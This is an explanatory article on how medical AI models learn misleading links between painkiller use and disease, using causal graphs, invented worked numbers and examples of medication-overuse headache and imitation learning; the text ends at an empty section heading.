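# How medical AI assistants learn misleading associations between symptoms, treatments and disease

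## What is the painkiller example, and what terms does it need?

A medical AI assistant is a program that takes in facts about a patient, such as symptoms, age and current medicines, and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or advice. Its developers build it from records of earlier patients rather than writing the medical rules by hand. They pair the records with the answers they want the program to give, then adjust the program until its outputs match those answers as often as possible. This process is called training, and the resulting program is called a model. The model can use anything in the records that helps match the answers, even if a doctor would not accept it as a reason.

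This works well as long as new patients resemble the old ones, but it can go wrong when a habit that shaped the old records no longer applies. Painkillers are a convenient example because people take them for many reasons, and a "yes" in the medicines column doesn't show the reason.

### Everitt's example

In May 2024, Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, presented a theoretical paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The paper was Richens and Everitt (2024), *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, and he needed a simple example to motivate it.

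In an example from Richens and Everitt's slides, developers train a medical assistant on users' symptoms and treatments, with labels for the disease each user actually had. These users take painkillers when they feel ill. A new user then mentions that a doctor prescribes them painkillers for recurring headaches. The question is whether the assistant will give this user correct advice.

The model may well misjudge the new user. Among the training users, taking a painkiller was decent evidence of being ill. The new user takes painkillers all the time, on good days and bad, so their pills are evidence only of headaches. A model that has learned to count painkillers towards illness will still do so, and will lean towards a disease the user does not have. It would make the opposite error with someone who dislikes pills and never takes them.

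The painkiller example is an illustration, and Everitt reports no experiment on it. The paper's experiments use simulated data from small, randomly generated environments with two binary variables, and its medical illustration is a different one, about a doctor who moves to a new ward.

In Everitt's version of the example, the *user* always takes painkillers, and the assistant has to diagnose what is wrong with the user. In the slides, a human doctor prescribes the painkillers, and the assistant earns its reward when its diagnosis matches the disease. The example is easy to misremember as one about an *assistant* that always prescribes painkillers because the doctors in its training data did. The slides make this mistake easier because they use the word "advice" in a question and label the change "prescribe painkiller".

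The model can fail in both versions, but for different reasons. In the diagnosis version, which is Everitt's, the developers trained the model to predict the right thing, because the labels are true diseases. The model fails because one of its inputs, painkiller use, means something different for the new user than it did for earlier users. If the new user had been like them, the model would have been about as accurate as it was in testing.

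In the prescription reading, the developers train the model to output the treatment each patient got. If nearly everyone with a headache got a painkiller, the model learns to recommend painkillers for headaches. Its training treats this as correct because the only standard is whether the output matches what was usually prescribed. The model can therefore go wrong even on familiar kinds of patients. If painkillers were a poor treatment for some patients in the training records, the model will still recommend them for similar patients.

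Following a prescription also changes the patient's body, whereas making a diagnosis does not. Richens and Everitt prove, roughly, that an agent which copes with a wide enough range of changed circumstances must have learned an approximate causal model. Their proof assumes that the agent's decisions do not influence the situation they are about. Diagnosis fits this assumption but prescription does not, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend beyond it.

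### The training distribution, and a shift away from it

The training distribution is the mix of patients, habits and records from which the developers drew their data. In the example, the patients are the assistant's early users, with whatever ages and diseases they had. They had a habit of taking a painkiller when they felt ill, and their records list symptoms, treatments and the true disease.

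Much of machine-learning theory assumes that future cases come from this same mix, each drawn independently of the others. Such data are called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that some learning algorithms provably approach the lowest achievable error when given enough i.i.d. data. The proof does not cover patients from a different mix.

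A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases a model is used on. We can think of a single headache patient as a draw from a different population, people with a standing prescription. The training data may well have included a few such people, but if they were rare, they barely affected the averages the model learned.

### A causal graph of the example

Everitt uses a causal graph to show exactly what has changed about the patients. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. His has four variables (demographics, disease, painkiller and symptoms) and a marker, the Greek letter σ, for the shift. The arrows below are a reconstruction based on his story and on published graphs of very similar problems, so his own drawing may differ in detail.

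- Demographics → disease: age, for instance, changes how common a disease is.
- Demographics → painkiller: some groups take painkillers more readily than others.
- Disease → painkiller: people who fall ill feel bad and take something for it.
- Disease → symptoms: the illness brings on pain, fever and so on.
- Painkiller → symptoms: the pill dulls them.

The closest precedent is a hypothetical tool in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin can relieve it. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The effects of cancer and aspirin on chest pain are the same in every hospital, but how readily doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers depends on local practice. *Counterfactual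 Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) generalizes the example to risk factors that cause a disease, symptoms that the disease causes, and treatments that also affect those symptoms. Everitt's variables fit easily into this scheme.

The reconstruction draws an arrow straight from disease to the painkiller, even though people presumably take painkillers because of their symptoms. This arrow stands for any part of feeling ill that leads people to take a painkiller but never enters the record. This is plausible, since few people type in everything they feel. The example needs this unrecorded part, because if the arrow ran from the recorded symptoms to the painkiller instead (it could not run both ways, since a causal graph of this kind contains no loops), a model that had the symptoms and demographics would already have everything that led to the pill and would gain nothing from the painkiller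 column.

### One mechanism changes and the others stay

Each variable in the graph has a mechanism, the rule that produces it from its direct causes. Schölkopf and colleagues write a mechanism as a function of the direct causes plus a random term, which covers whatever the graph leaves out. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the probability of any complete patient record:

P(demographics, disease, painkiller, symptoms) = P(demographics) × P(disease | demographics) × P(painkiller | disease, demographics) × P(symptoms | disease, painkiller)

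The vertical bar means "given". The third factor is the treatment policy, meaning the habits or rules doctors and patients use to decide who gets which treatment. The new user changes only this factor.

| Variable | Mechanism among the training users | Mechanism for the new user |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Whoever happens to use the assistant | Same |
| Disease | Risk varies with age and the like | Same |
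| Painkiller | People take one when they feel ill | The user takes one regularly, ill or not |
| Symptoms | Disease brings them on, painkillers dull them | Same |

It is a common assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the principle of independent causal mechanisms. From it they derive the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the factors. Everitt's slides cite them for this. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) made the same point a year before the slides, using pictures and the example of a change in the weather.

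Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the principle with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries' stations stand at different altitudes, so their data sets look different. But physics determines how altitude affects temperature, so that relationship should be nearly the same in both countries. A rule for guessing a station's altitude from its temperature carries over less well, because it depends on how many stations each country has put on mountains.

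Diagnosis is a reverse rule of this sort. It starts from effects, the symptoms and the pill, and works back to the disease. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a disease given everything in the record is proportional to

P(disease | demographics) × P(painkiller | disease, demographics) × P(symptoms | disease, painkiller)

and there in the middle sits the treatment policy. So the correct diagnosis changes when people's painkiller habits change, even though nothing about diseases or bodies has. The new user is equally likely to take a painkiller whether ill or well. For such a person the middle factor is the same for every disease and drops out of the comparison, and the correct diagnosis rests on the other two. A model that fitted the training data still has the old factor built in.

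The painkiller does not drop out completely, because it also appears in the last factor. A normal temperature is weaker evidence of health in somebody who has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Subbaswamy and Saria distinguish between stable and unstable paths through a graph. The effect of a painkiller on symptoms is stable because it depends on pharmacology, so a model may rely on it anywhere, while who takes painkillers is unstable because it depends on custom. A model that takes both painkiller use and symptoms as inputs will normally learn both kinds of information together, and nothing in the training data marks which is which.

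People with recurring headaches probably differ from other users in age and in their other illnesses, which would change the first two rows of the table as well. If "disease" included headache disorders, the new user would have one, and the model would be right to predict it. The example works cleanly only if "disease" means a separate illness, such as an infection, and the headaches count as a standing condition outside the graph.

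### Interventions and confounders

An intervention is a change made to a mechanism from outside the system. Predicting the result of an intervention is a different task from predicting from an observation. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of open umbrellas, which suggest that it is raining, although closing them does not stop the rain. Likewise, taking a painkiller suggests illness among the training users, but giving a healthy person a painkiller does not cause an infection.

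A hard intervention, written do(painkiller = yes), fixes a variable's value and so cuts every arrow into it. A soft intervention changes the rule that determines the value, and the variable may still depend on its causes. Everitt describes distribution shifts in general as soft interventions, and Richens and Everitt define a hard intervention as the extreme case where the new rule is a constant. The new user, taken alone, is a hard intervention because the answer is "yes" whatever the disease, so painkiller use gives no evidence of illness. In a clinic where 30% of patients have a standing prescription and the rest behave like the training users, the chance that a patient takes a painkiller is 0.3 + 0.7 × the old chance. This is a soft intervention because the chance still rises with illness, but less steeply, so painkiller use in that clinic is weak evidence of illness.

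Researchers call a clinic like this an environment, meaning one setting, such as a hospital or a period, with its own version of some mechanisms. In their theorem, Richens and Everitt let the agent know which intervention has taken place. The new user's remark about the doctor is this kind of information, because it identifies which mechanism has changed and how. A model whose only input on the subject is a yes-or-no column for painkillers has no way to receive it.

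A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together. Demographic variables such as age can be confounders. If older people are ill more often and also take more painkillers, then illness and painkiller use will be correlated in the data even if nobody took a painkiller because of the illness. A model can remove this part of the correlation only if the record includes age, which lets it in effect compare people of the same age. In the aspirin example of Subbaswamy and colleagues, the confounder is smoking. Nobody in their graph takes aspirin because of lung cancer, but smokers are more likely both to take aspirin and to have lung cancer. Everitt's example does not need a confounder, because illness itself leads people to take painkillers.

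### Spurious associations and shortcuts

That last point complicates the use of the word "spurious". In statistics and most of the sciences, according to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. The paper's example is the link between the tide and the amount of light at night. Neither affects the other, but the link is stable and could be useful because the moon affects both. The link between painkillers and illness is causal, since illness makes people take painkillers, but it is unsafe to rely on.

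The formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, doesn't quite fit either. It requires an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label, but painkillers predict illness well among the training users. The link is unreliable because it depends on a habit, which could change. For this problem, then, a spurious association is a statistical link that helps prediction in the training data but does not hold once the circumstances that produced it change. Whether a link counts as spurious therefore depends on which changes one expects. The painkiller link would be harmless if every future user took painkillers only when they felt ill.

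A shortcut is a decision rule that a model builds on a spurious association in the data. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The paper separates shortcuts from overfitting: an overfitted model fits its training cases but fails on new cases from the same source, whereas a shortcut still works on those new cases. If Everitt's developers had set aside a random tenth of their users to test the model, those users would also have taken painkillers when they felt ill, so the rule "painkiller, therefore probably ill" would have raised the score.

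## How does painkiller use mislead a diagnosis, in numbers?

A small calculation shows how misleading it can be to assume that a patient who takes painkillers is probably ill. All its numbers are invented, because Richens and Everitt give none for their example.

Suppose that 10% of the assistant's users are ill, meaning they have an infection when they write in, and the rest are well. Among ill users, 80% have taken a painkiller, compared with 10% of well users. The record contains one symptom, fever, recorded as yes or no. Fever appears in 90% of ill users who have not taken a painkiller but in only 40% of those who have, because common painkillers such as paracetamol and ibuprofen also reduce fever. It appears in 5% of well users, whether or not they have taken a painkiller. The example leaves out age and other demographics to keep the arithmetic short.

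Of 10,000 such users, 1,000 are ill. Of those, 800 have taken a painkiller, and 320 of the 800 have a fever. The other 9,000 users are well. Of those, 900 have taken a painkiller, and 45 of the 900 have a fever. So 365 users have both a fever and a painkiller on record, and 320 of them (88%) are ill. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Record | Ill | Well | Risk of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
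| Fever and painkiller | 320 | 45 | 88% |
| Painkiller, no fever | 480 | 855 | 36% |
| Fever, no painkiller | 180 | 405 | 31% |
| Neither | 20 | 7,695 | 0.3% |

A perfectly trained model outputs the values in the last column. For these users, a painkiller without a fever is a slightly worse sign than a fever without a painkiller, because most ill users have taken a painkiller, and it has removed many of their fevers.

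Bayes' rule gives the same answers and shows how painkiller use affects them. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the number of ill users for each well one. Before looking at the record, the odds are 1 to 9. Painkiller use is eight times as common among the ill (80% against 10%), so seeing it in the record multiplies the odds by 8. Among painkiller takers, fever is also eight times as common in the ill (40% against 5%), so seeing a fever multiplies the odds by 8 again. The resulting odds are 64 to 9, or an 88% probability of being ill. The first factor of 8 comes entirely from people's habits, and the second from how infections and painkillers affect body temperature.

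### When everyone takes painkillers

Next, 10,000 people who take painkillers every day for recurring headaches start using the same model. As before, 10% of them have an infection, and painkillers have the same effect on fever, so 400 of the 1,000 ill people and 450 of the 9,000 well people have a fever. The true risk of infection is 400 in 850, or 47%, for those with a fever, and 600 in 9,150, or 7%, for those without.

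The model still gives 88% and 36%, because these people's records look just like ones it has seen before. But in this group, ill and well people are equally likely to have taken a painkiller, so taking one shouldn't change the odds. The model multiplies them by 8, which makes its odds exactly eight times what they should be in both cases.

The model's average predicted risk is 40%, in a group where 10% are ill. If the assistant flags anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it flags all 10,000 people, and 9,000 of them are not ill. The same threshold worked fairly well among the training users, where it flagged 2,285 people, including 980 of the 1,000 who were ill.

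For the headache group, the model's risk estimates are now worse than telling everyone "10%" without looking at their records. The Brier score, a standard measure of risk estimates, is the average squared gap between the stated risk and the actual outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well), so lower is better. The model scores 0.17 on this group, while telling everyone "10%" would score 0.09.

The model makes the opposite error for people who never take painkillers, underestimating their risk of infection. Their true risk is 67% with a fever and 1.2% without, but the model estimates 31% and 0.3%. With a slightly higher alarm threshold, the assistant would miss every infection in this group.

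Most real changes would be less extreme than either case. In the clinic described earlier, 30% of patients have a standing prescription. A patient who has taken a painkiller has a true risk of 67% with a fever and 14% without, so the model's estimates of 88% and 36% are still too high, though by less. Its estimates for patients who have not taken a painkiller are correct, because all of those patients follow the old habit.

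### The model made no training error

Longer training, or more data from the same kind of users, would not have prevented this. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only four possible records, and the model already gave each one its actual rate of illness, which is the best any model can do with those inputs.

The painkiller column was also useful for predicting illness in the training users. Without it, a model could only separate users with a fever from users without one. At the 30% threshold, that model would catch 500 of the 1,000 ill training users, compared with 980 for the model with the column. It would raise fewer false alarms (450 against 1,305), but its risk estimates would be worse overall, with a Brier score of 0.071 against 0.049. A developer who compared the models' risk estimates on training users, or on similar users, would therefore choose the model with the column, which later fails.

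*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "anti-causal features shift". The disease is as common as before, but the way it shows up in the model's inputs has changed. The shift is "anti-causal" because diagnosis means inferring a cause, the disease, from its effects.

The name matters because importance weighting, a common remedy for distribution shift, doesn't work here. It makes training cases count for more if they resemble the new cases. In this example, it would give extra weight to the training users who took painkillers, but it wouldn't change the share of them who were ill, which was 88% of those with a fever and 36% of those without. Butler and colleagues open with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there is different, and weighting does not fix that model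 either. They also warn that several things usually change at once in healthcare, so the example is simpler than a real case would be.

### Deleting the column, and a better rule

Deleting the painkiller column and retraining the model removes nearly all of the error, and would be good enough for many purposes. Half of the ill training users have a fever (320 + 180 out of 1,000), so the retrained model gives a risk of 53% with a fever and 5.5% without. The true figures for the headache group are 47% and 6.6%.

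The retrained model's estimate is inexact because painkillers also suppress fever. The model learned how often ill people have a fever from a group in which 80% of them took painkillers, but in the headache group all of them do. The error is small only because the two percentages are close. If 10% of the ill training users had taken a painkiller, 85% of all the ill users would have had a fever, and the retrained model would estimate the risk for someone without a fever at 1.7%, about a quarter of the true risk for a headache patient.

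A better rule keeps the painkiller column but uses it only to allow for the painkiller's effect on fever, not as evidence of illness. The odds calculation then drops the first 8 and keeps the second. The odds for a painkiller taker with a fever become 8 to 9, or 47%, which is the correct answer.

| Record | Trained model | Column deleted | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and painkiller | 88% | 53% | 47% |
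| Painkiller, no fever | 36% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Fever, no painkiller | 31% | 53% | 67% |
| Neither | 0.3% | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The better rule is correct for the headache group and for people who never take painkillers, but it does poorly on the original users. Its Brier score on them is 0.074, slightly worse even than deleting the column, because it discards the useful information in their habit.

The better rule also can't detect infections that painkillers have hidden. Of the 1,000 ill people in the headache group, 600 have no fever, and their records are identical to those of 8,550 well people. At the 30% threshold, the rule catches the other 400 and misses these 600. Detecting them would require more information, such as a cough or a blood test result.

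### The same structure with aspirin and beta blockers

The better rule is not new. Subbaswamy and colleagues derived it for their example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Their estimate of the probability of cancer is proportional to

P(cancer) × P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin)

The prescribing habit does not appear in it. The method is called "graph surgery" because it removes the arrows pointing to aspirin, as a hard intervention does.

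Keeping only the safe columns leaves the model with too little information. Dropping the aspirin column leaves chest pain, which is unsafe on its own because the number of cancer patients who report it depends on how many of them take aspirin. Without either column, the model can use only the overall rate of lung cancer, whereas graph surgery can still use both columns.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, varying how strongly smoking led to aspirin use. An ordinary regression made the smallest errors close to the training conditions, but its errors grew quickly further away, while those of graph surgery stayed level. Predicting the overall average was as steady as graph surgery but less accurate. The painkiller table shows the same trade-off, since the rule that is best for the training users fails when habits change.

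In an earlier example from Subbaswamy and Saria, a drug imitates a symptom instead of hiding it. A hospital screens patients for meningitis, which can make blood pressure drop dangerously low. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. Beta blockers lower blood pressure too. The proposed correction estimates what a patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug and bases the prediction on that figure. It relies on the strong assumption that the effects of the disease and the drug simply add together.

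Subbaswamy and Saria tried this correction on real hospital records from 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects the blood. The inputs were age, chronic conditions, a measure of blood clotting, and recent treatments, including aspirin and other anti-inflammatory painkillers. To create a misleading link, they randomly removed 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment look like a much stronger sign of sepsis than it was.

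Subbaswamy and Saria scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the sick patients with fewer false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.02. On data with the misleading link, the ordinary model scored 0.45 and the corrected one 0.38. On data without it, the ordinary model fell to 0.24 and the corrected one only to 0.30. The link may not explain the whole fall, because sepsis was also rarer in the data without it (1.4% of patients against 2%), which tends to lower this score. Subbaswamy and Saria also knew what to correct for, because they had planted the link themselves. A later section on real medical systems covers cases where nobody planted the link.

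### When the shortcut would not arise

The painkiller column adds nothing, as the causal graph implied, if the record already contains everything that leads people to take a painkiller.

Suppose users decide whether to take a painkiller based only on a thermometer reading. Of those with a fever, 90% take one, and of those without, 10% do. The assistant records the temperature before the painkiller has any effect. Out of 10,000 users, 1,350 have a fever, of whom 900 are ill and 450 are well. Among those with a fever who take a painkiller, 810 are ill and 405 are well, so the risk of illness is 67%. Among those with a fever who don't, 90 are ill and 45 are well, so the risk is also 67%. A perfectly trained model would therefore give the same answers with or without the painkiller column, and a change in who takes painkillers would not affect them.

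This depends on two conditions, both easy to break. First, the record must be complete. If it shows only "fever: yes" but people decide whether to take a painkiller based on how high the fever is, painkiller use again carries extra information about illness. Second, the painkiller must not change the recorded symptoms. If users take their temperature after the painkiller has worked, its use becomes a clue to a fever that has disappeared.

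Subbaswamy and Saria's simulation of the meningitis example supports the first condition. When the regression included patients' smoking status, its error stayed the same however much the prescribing habit changed. Without smoking status, the error grew roughly with the square of the change.

### How realistic are the invented numbers?

The calculation assumes that ill people take painkillers more often, that painkillers hide fever, and that painkiller use differs between groups. There is some evidence for each assumption.

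*Effect of antipyretics on performance of influenza surveillance in Ghana* (Frimpong, Ampofo and colleagues, 2022) covers 321 patients with a cough and a measured or reported fever who were tested for influenza. Antipyretics are drugs that lower fever, and they include most common painkillers. At the clinic, 236 of the patients had a temperature below 38°C. Of these, 16 of the 77 who had recently taken an antipyretic had influenza (21%), compared with 23 of the 159 who had not (14%). Taking the drug was therefore a sign of influenza in this group, as in the invented table.

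In the invented data, among users without a fever, painkiller use is almost ten times as common in the ill as in the well. In the Ghanaian study, antipyretic use was only about 1.3 times as common in patients with influenza as in those without it, and a difference that small could easily be chance in groups of this size. But every patient in the study had a cough and some history of fever, so the study compared influenza with other feverish illnesses. A comparison with healthy people would probably show a stronger link.

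Of the study's 69 influenza cases, 39 had no measured fever when they arrived. Only 16 of those 39 had taken an antipyretic, so masking by these drugs can't explain most of the cases without measured fever.

Data from Japan are even more limited. Nishiura and Kamiya (2011), in *Fever screening during the influenza (H1N1-2009) pandemic at Narita International Airport, Japan*, analysed nine passengers with confirmed swine flu, five of whom had taken cold medicines containing antipyretics. Two of the nine had a temperature of 38°C or more on arrival: one of the six who had taken any medication, including an antibiotic, and one of the three who had taken none. The lower proportion with fever among medicated passengers is consistent with masking, but a difference of one passenger would change the result. Frimpong and colleagues cite this study as showing that 55.6% of cases would have been missed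 because of antipyretics, but that figure is only the share of cases who had taken them.

The pharmacology is better supported than these counts. As the example assumes, *The cycle of infectious fever*, a review, describes antipyretics as masking symptoms without curing the infection. It adds that fever is often the main sign of a life-threatening infection in patients with very few white blood cells, so a hidden fever matters most for them. Masking can mislead people as well as models. According to another review, *Let fever do its job*, an early report from Germany of COVID-19 spreading from a person without symptoms was mistaken, because that person had taken an antipyretic for a fever.

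The best evidence that painkiller habits differ between countries is *Analgesic antipyretic use among young children in the TEDDY study*, which compares parents' reports from four countries. For ibuprofen and similar drugs, 26.3% of the use reported by American parents was without fever or infection, compared with 7.7% in Finland, 5.9% in Germany and 3.7% in Sweden. For paracetamol, the American figure was 40.4%, again significantly higher than in the other three countries. A recorded dose of ibuprofen therefore meant a fever or an infection about 96% of the time in Sweden, but about 74% of the time in the United States. A model trained on the Swedish children would overestimate how likely an American child given ibuprofen is to have a fever or an infection.

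## What happens when the model prescribes instead of diagnosing?

In the prescription version of the example, where the model learns to copy past treatments, a rule that recommends a painkiller to every patient can score very well. The numbers below are again invented.

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a general practice with a headache. A painkiller is the right treatment for 940 of them. Another 50 have medication-overuse headache, a disorder caused by taking headache medicine too often, so more painkillers are the wrong treatment. The other 10 have an emergency such as a brain haemorrhage or meningitis, and sending them home with only a painkiller could kill them. These proportions are different at a specialist headache clinic.

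| | General practice | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller is right | 940 | 500 |
| Medication-overuse headache | 50 | 450 |
| Emergency | 10 | 50 |
| Score of "always a painkiller" | 94% | 50% |

Here the two places differ in how common each kind of headache is, whereas in the diagnosis example they differed in people's painkiller habits. The right treatment for each kind is the same in both places, so a model that could tell the three kinds apart would score 100% in both.

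Training on the general practice's patients rewards a model very little for learning the difference. A rule that always prescribes a painkiller scores 94%, and catching every emergency would add only 1 percentage point. A safer rule can even score lower. Suppose a rule sends all 10 emergencies for urgent tests, along with 50 people who needed only a painkiller, and gives everyone else a painkiller. It misses no emergency but scores 90%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

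### The medicine behind the numbers

The current definition of medication-overuse headache comes from the third edition of the International Classification of Headache Disorders, or ICHD-3. The patient must have an existing headache disorder, such as migraine, and have headaches on at least 15 days a month. They must have regularly overused headache medicine for more than three months, and no other diagnosis can better explain the headaches.

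The threshold for overuse depends on the drug. The review *Medication-overuse headache* (Melchior, Carlsen and Jensen, 2026) gives it as 15 days a month for simple painkillers and 10 days a month for opioids, combination painkillers and the migraine drugs triptans and ergotamines. These thresholds rest on expert opinion rather than formal evidence, according to ICHD-3, the third edition of the international headache classification. They may change in the fourth edition. The committee working on it has already discussed this disorder, according to the International Headache Society's *Classification workshop report Sep25* (2026).

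By these criteria, the user in the diagnosis example who takes daily painkillers for recurring headaches may well have medication-overuse headache. An assistant could correctly rule out an infection and still do harm by suggesting another painkiller.

Melchior and colleagues put the disorder's prevalence at about 1–2% of people worldwide, with figures above 7% in Russia and Zambia. Among patients treated for chronic headache, the share is 30–70%. The disorder accounts for about half of all visits to specialist headache centres, according to another review, *An exploration of possible future non-pharmacological multidisciplinary treatments to potentiate withdrawal strategy*. The invented 45% for the specialist clinic is therefore realistic. The 5% for emergencies there is probably too high, because people with a sudden, terrible headache tend to go to an emergency department. However, the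 rule's score depends only on the 500 patients for whom a painkiller is right.

The main treatment is withdrawal, in which patients either stop the drug completely or limit it to two days a week, often while starting a preventive medicine. In a Norwegian study that Melchior and colleagues cite, simple advice from general practitioners cut painkiller use from 22 days a month to 6. The right response for many of the 50 patients is therefore an explanation, which a model that can only output drug names cannot give.

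Doctors still disagree about how much of the disorder the drugs cause. Frequent headaches lead people to take more pills, and patients often agree to stop the drugs when their headaches are at their worst, so some would have improved even if they had kept taking them. Melchior and colleagues conclude that overuse can both result from frequent headaches and cause more of them.

For the emergencies, doctors rely on warning signs, or "red flags". The researchers behind *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* compared ten North American guidelines and found seven signs that the guidelines consistently flagged:

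- a "thunderclap" headache, which is severe and starts suddenly
- a stiff neck or other signs of irritation around the brain
- a focal neurological deficit, such as weakness on one side
- swelling of the optic nerve
- signs of an illness affecting the whole body
- signs of temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head
- the "worst headache of their life" in somebody aged 40 or over

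Fever, a stiff neck, confusion and a weakened immune system are among the best predictors of an infection in or around the brain, according to *Headache Attributed to Infection*. A painkiller can hide the fever. Researchers have not done the prospective studies needed to show how well red flags work in general, according to *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache*. At best, a model could learn to use these signs as well as doctors do, and only if the records it learns from include them.

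### Bad labels are a separate problem

The scores above compare the rule with the right treatment, but real records show what doctors did. Suppose the doctors in the general practice gave painkillers to 40 of the 50 overuse patients, advised the other 10 to withdraw, and sent all 10 emergencies for tests. The rule "always a painkiller" agrees with 980 of the 1,000 records, or 98%, but it is still right for only 940 patients, or 94%. The extra 4 points come from the 40 overuse patients to whom the doctors wrongly gave painkillers.

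More records of this kind will not correct the rule. A set of 100,000 would include 5,000 overuse patients, 4,000 of them labeled with a painkiller.

Adding a better input doesn't help either. Suppose the developers add a column for the number of days a month each patient takes painkillers. If the labels showed the right treatment, a model could use this column to identify the overuse patients and learn to recommend withdrawal, and it would do much better at the specialist clinic too. With the doctors' labels, the model can still identify these patients, but 80% of them got painkillers. A model that outputs the most common treatment for each kind of patient will keep recommending painkillers to them, in the general practice and everywhere else.

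The developers would need different labels, such as an expert's judgement of each case or a record of how the patients fared. *MiranDa* (2024), a paper on a medication-recommendation model, also warns that prescribing errors in a database can misdirect models.

### Predicting the prescription, or estimating what helps

A model that copies prescriptions learns doctors' habits. It estimates P(treatment | symptoms), the share of similar patients who got each treatment. To choose a treatment well, it would need the expected outcome under do(treatment) for patients with those symptoms, which is the average result if every such patient were given the treatment, whatever their doctor would otherwise have chosen.

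Comparing patients who got different treatments can give a wrong estimate of the second quantity. Suppose half of the 50 overuse patients have a milder form of the disorder and half a more severe form, and doctors mostly suggest withdrawal to the milder cases because they expect those patients to manage it. The outcome is the number of headache days a month, half a year later.

| | Patients given painkillers | Their headache days | Patients advised to withdraw | Their headache days |
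|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 16 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| More severe | 24 | 26 | 1 | 20 |

In both rows, withdrawal reduces headache days by 6 a month. But patients given painkillers average 22.8 headache days overall, and those who withdrew average 12.8, so simply comparing the two averages suggests a reduction of 10 days. The extra 4 days appear because the patients who withdrew mostly had milder cases to begin with.

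The correction is to compare like with like, and then average over all the patients:

E(outcome | do(treatment)) = sum over severity of P(severity) × E(outcome | treatment, severity)

If everybody takes painkillers, this gives (18 + 26) / 2 = 22 days. If everybody withdraws, it gives (12 + 20) / 2 = 16 days, so the difference is 6 days, which is correct. The formula works only if the record includes severity and nothing else affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome. It also requires some patients at each level of severity to have had each treatment, and here the figure for severe cases who withdrew comes from a single patient.

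In this example the simple comparison favours the right treatment, but in other cases it can favour the wrong one. With confounding by indication, for instance, a treatment looks harmful because sicker patients get it. A model that only copies prescriptions doesn't use outcomes. It recommends painkillers because 80% of these patients got them, and it would do the same even if withdrawal cured everyone.

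### Prescribing changes the later data

A prescription changes the patient's body, so it can also change the records that later models learn from. If a patient takes painkillers on too many days this month, they may have more headaches next month and then take more painkillers. A causal graph can show this without a loop if it has a separate copy of each variable for each month.

Suppose the general practice adopts the rule "always a painkiller", and that each year this moves 10 of the 940 patients into the overuse group. After five years, a painkiller is right for 890 patients and 100 have medication-overuse headache, so the rule's true score has fallen from 94% to 89%. But if the doctors have followed the advice at every visit, every new record lists a painkiller, and the rule agrees with 100% of them. A developer who retrained the model on these records would also lose the old records'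 few good examples, the 10 patients whom doctors advised to withdraw from painkillers and the 10 they sent for tests.

Ten a year is a pessimistic guess. A Norwegian population study cited by Melchior and colleagues found 0.72 new cases per 1,000 people a year, although people who see a doctor about headaches are at higher risk than the general population. Doctors would also be unlikely to follow such advice when a patient has obvious warning signs. But the agreement score would rise under much milder assumptions, because it increases whenever doctors defer to the model, whether or not the model is right.

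### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Training a program to reproduce an expert's actions is called imitation learning, and most research on it concerns robots, driving and games. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes a basic problem with this method. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the imitator gets every input the expert used but has no information about which inputs caused the expert's actions and which merely varied with them.

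*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee in lessons where the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It will then grasp the cup in every lesson but fail when somebody moves the bowl.

In De Haan and colleagues' remedy, the program first learns a range of policies, each based on a different guess about which inputs matter, and then tries some of them out to see which guess is correct. They tested this only in simplified, artificial settings. In medicine, the program would have to try out doubtful policies on patients. Newer remedies include *GABRIL* (2025), which steers the imitator towards the relevant parts of an image using recordings of where human demonstrators looked.

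*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of the problem, the "copycat". Experts often repeat an action several times in a row, so an imitator that can use past actions as input may learn just to repeat the last one.

A model could easily learn this kind of copying from repeat prescriptions. Models that recommend medicines often use the patient's earlier prescriptions as an input, and *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) notes that a model can draw on previous use when it predicts a continued drug. This is sensible for a blood-pressure pill, but a long run of painkiller prescriptions may be the best reason to stop. A copycat model would recommend a painkiller most strongly for the patients who have already had too many. This prediction is an inference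 from how copycat models work, and the 2020 paper did not test it on prescriptions.

### Sepsis policies learned from records

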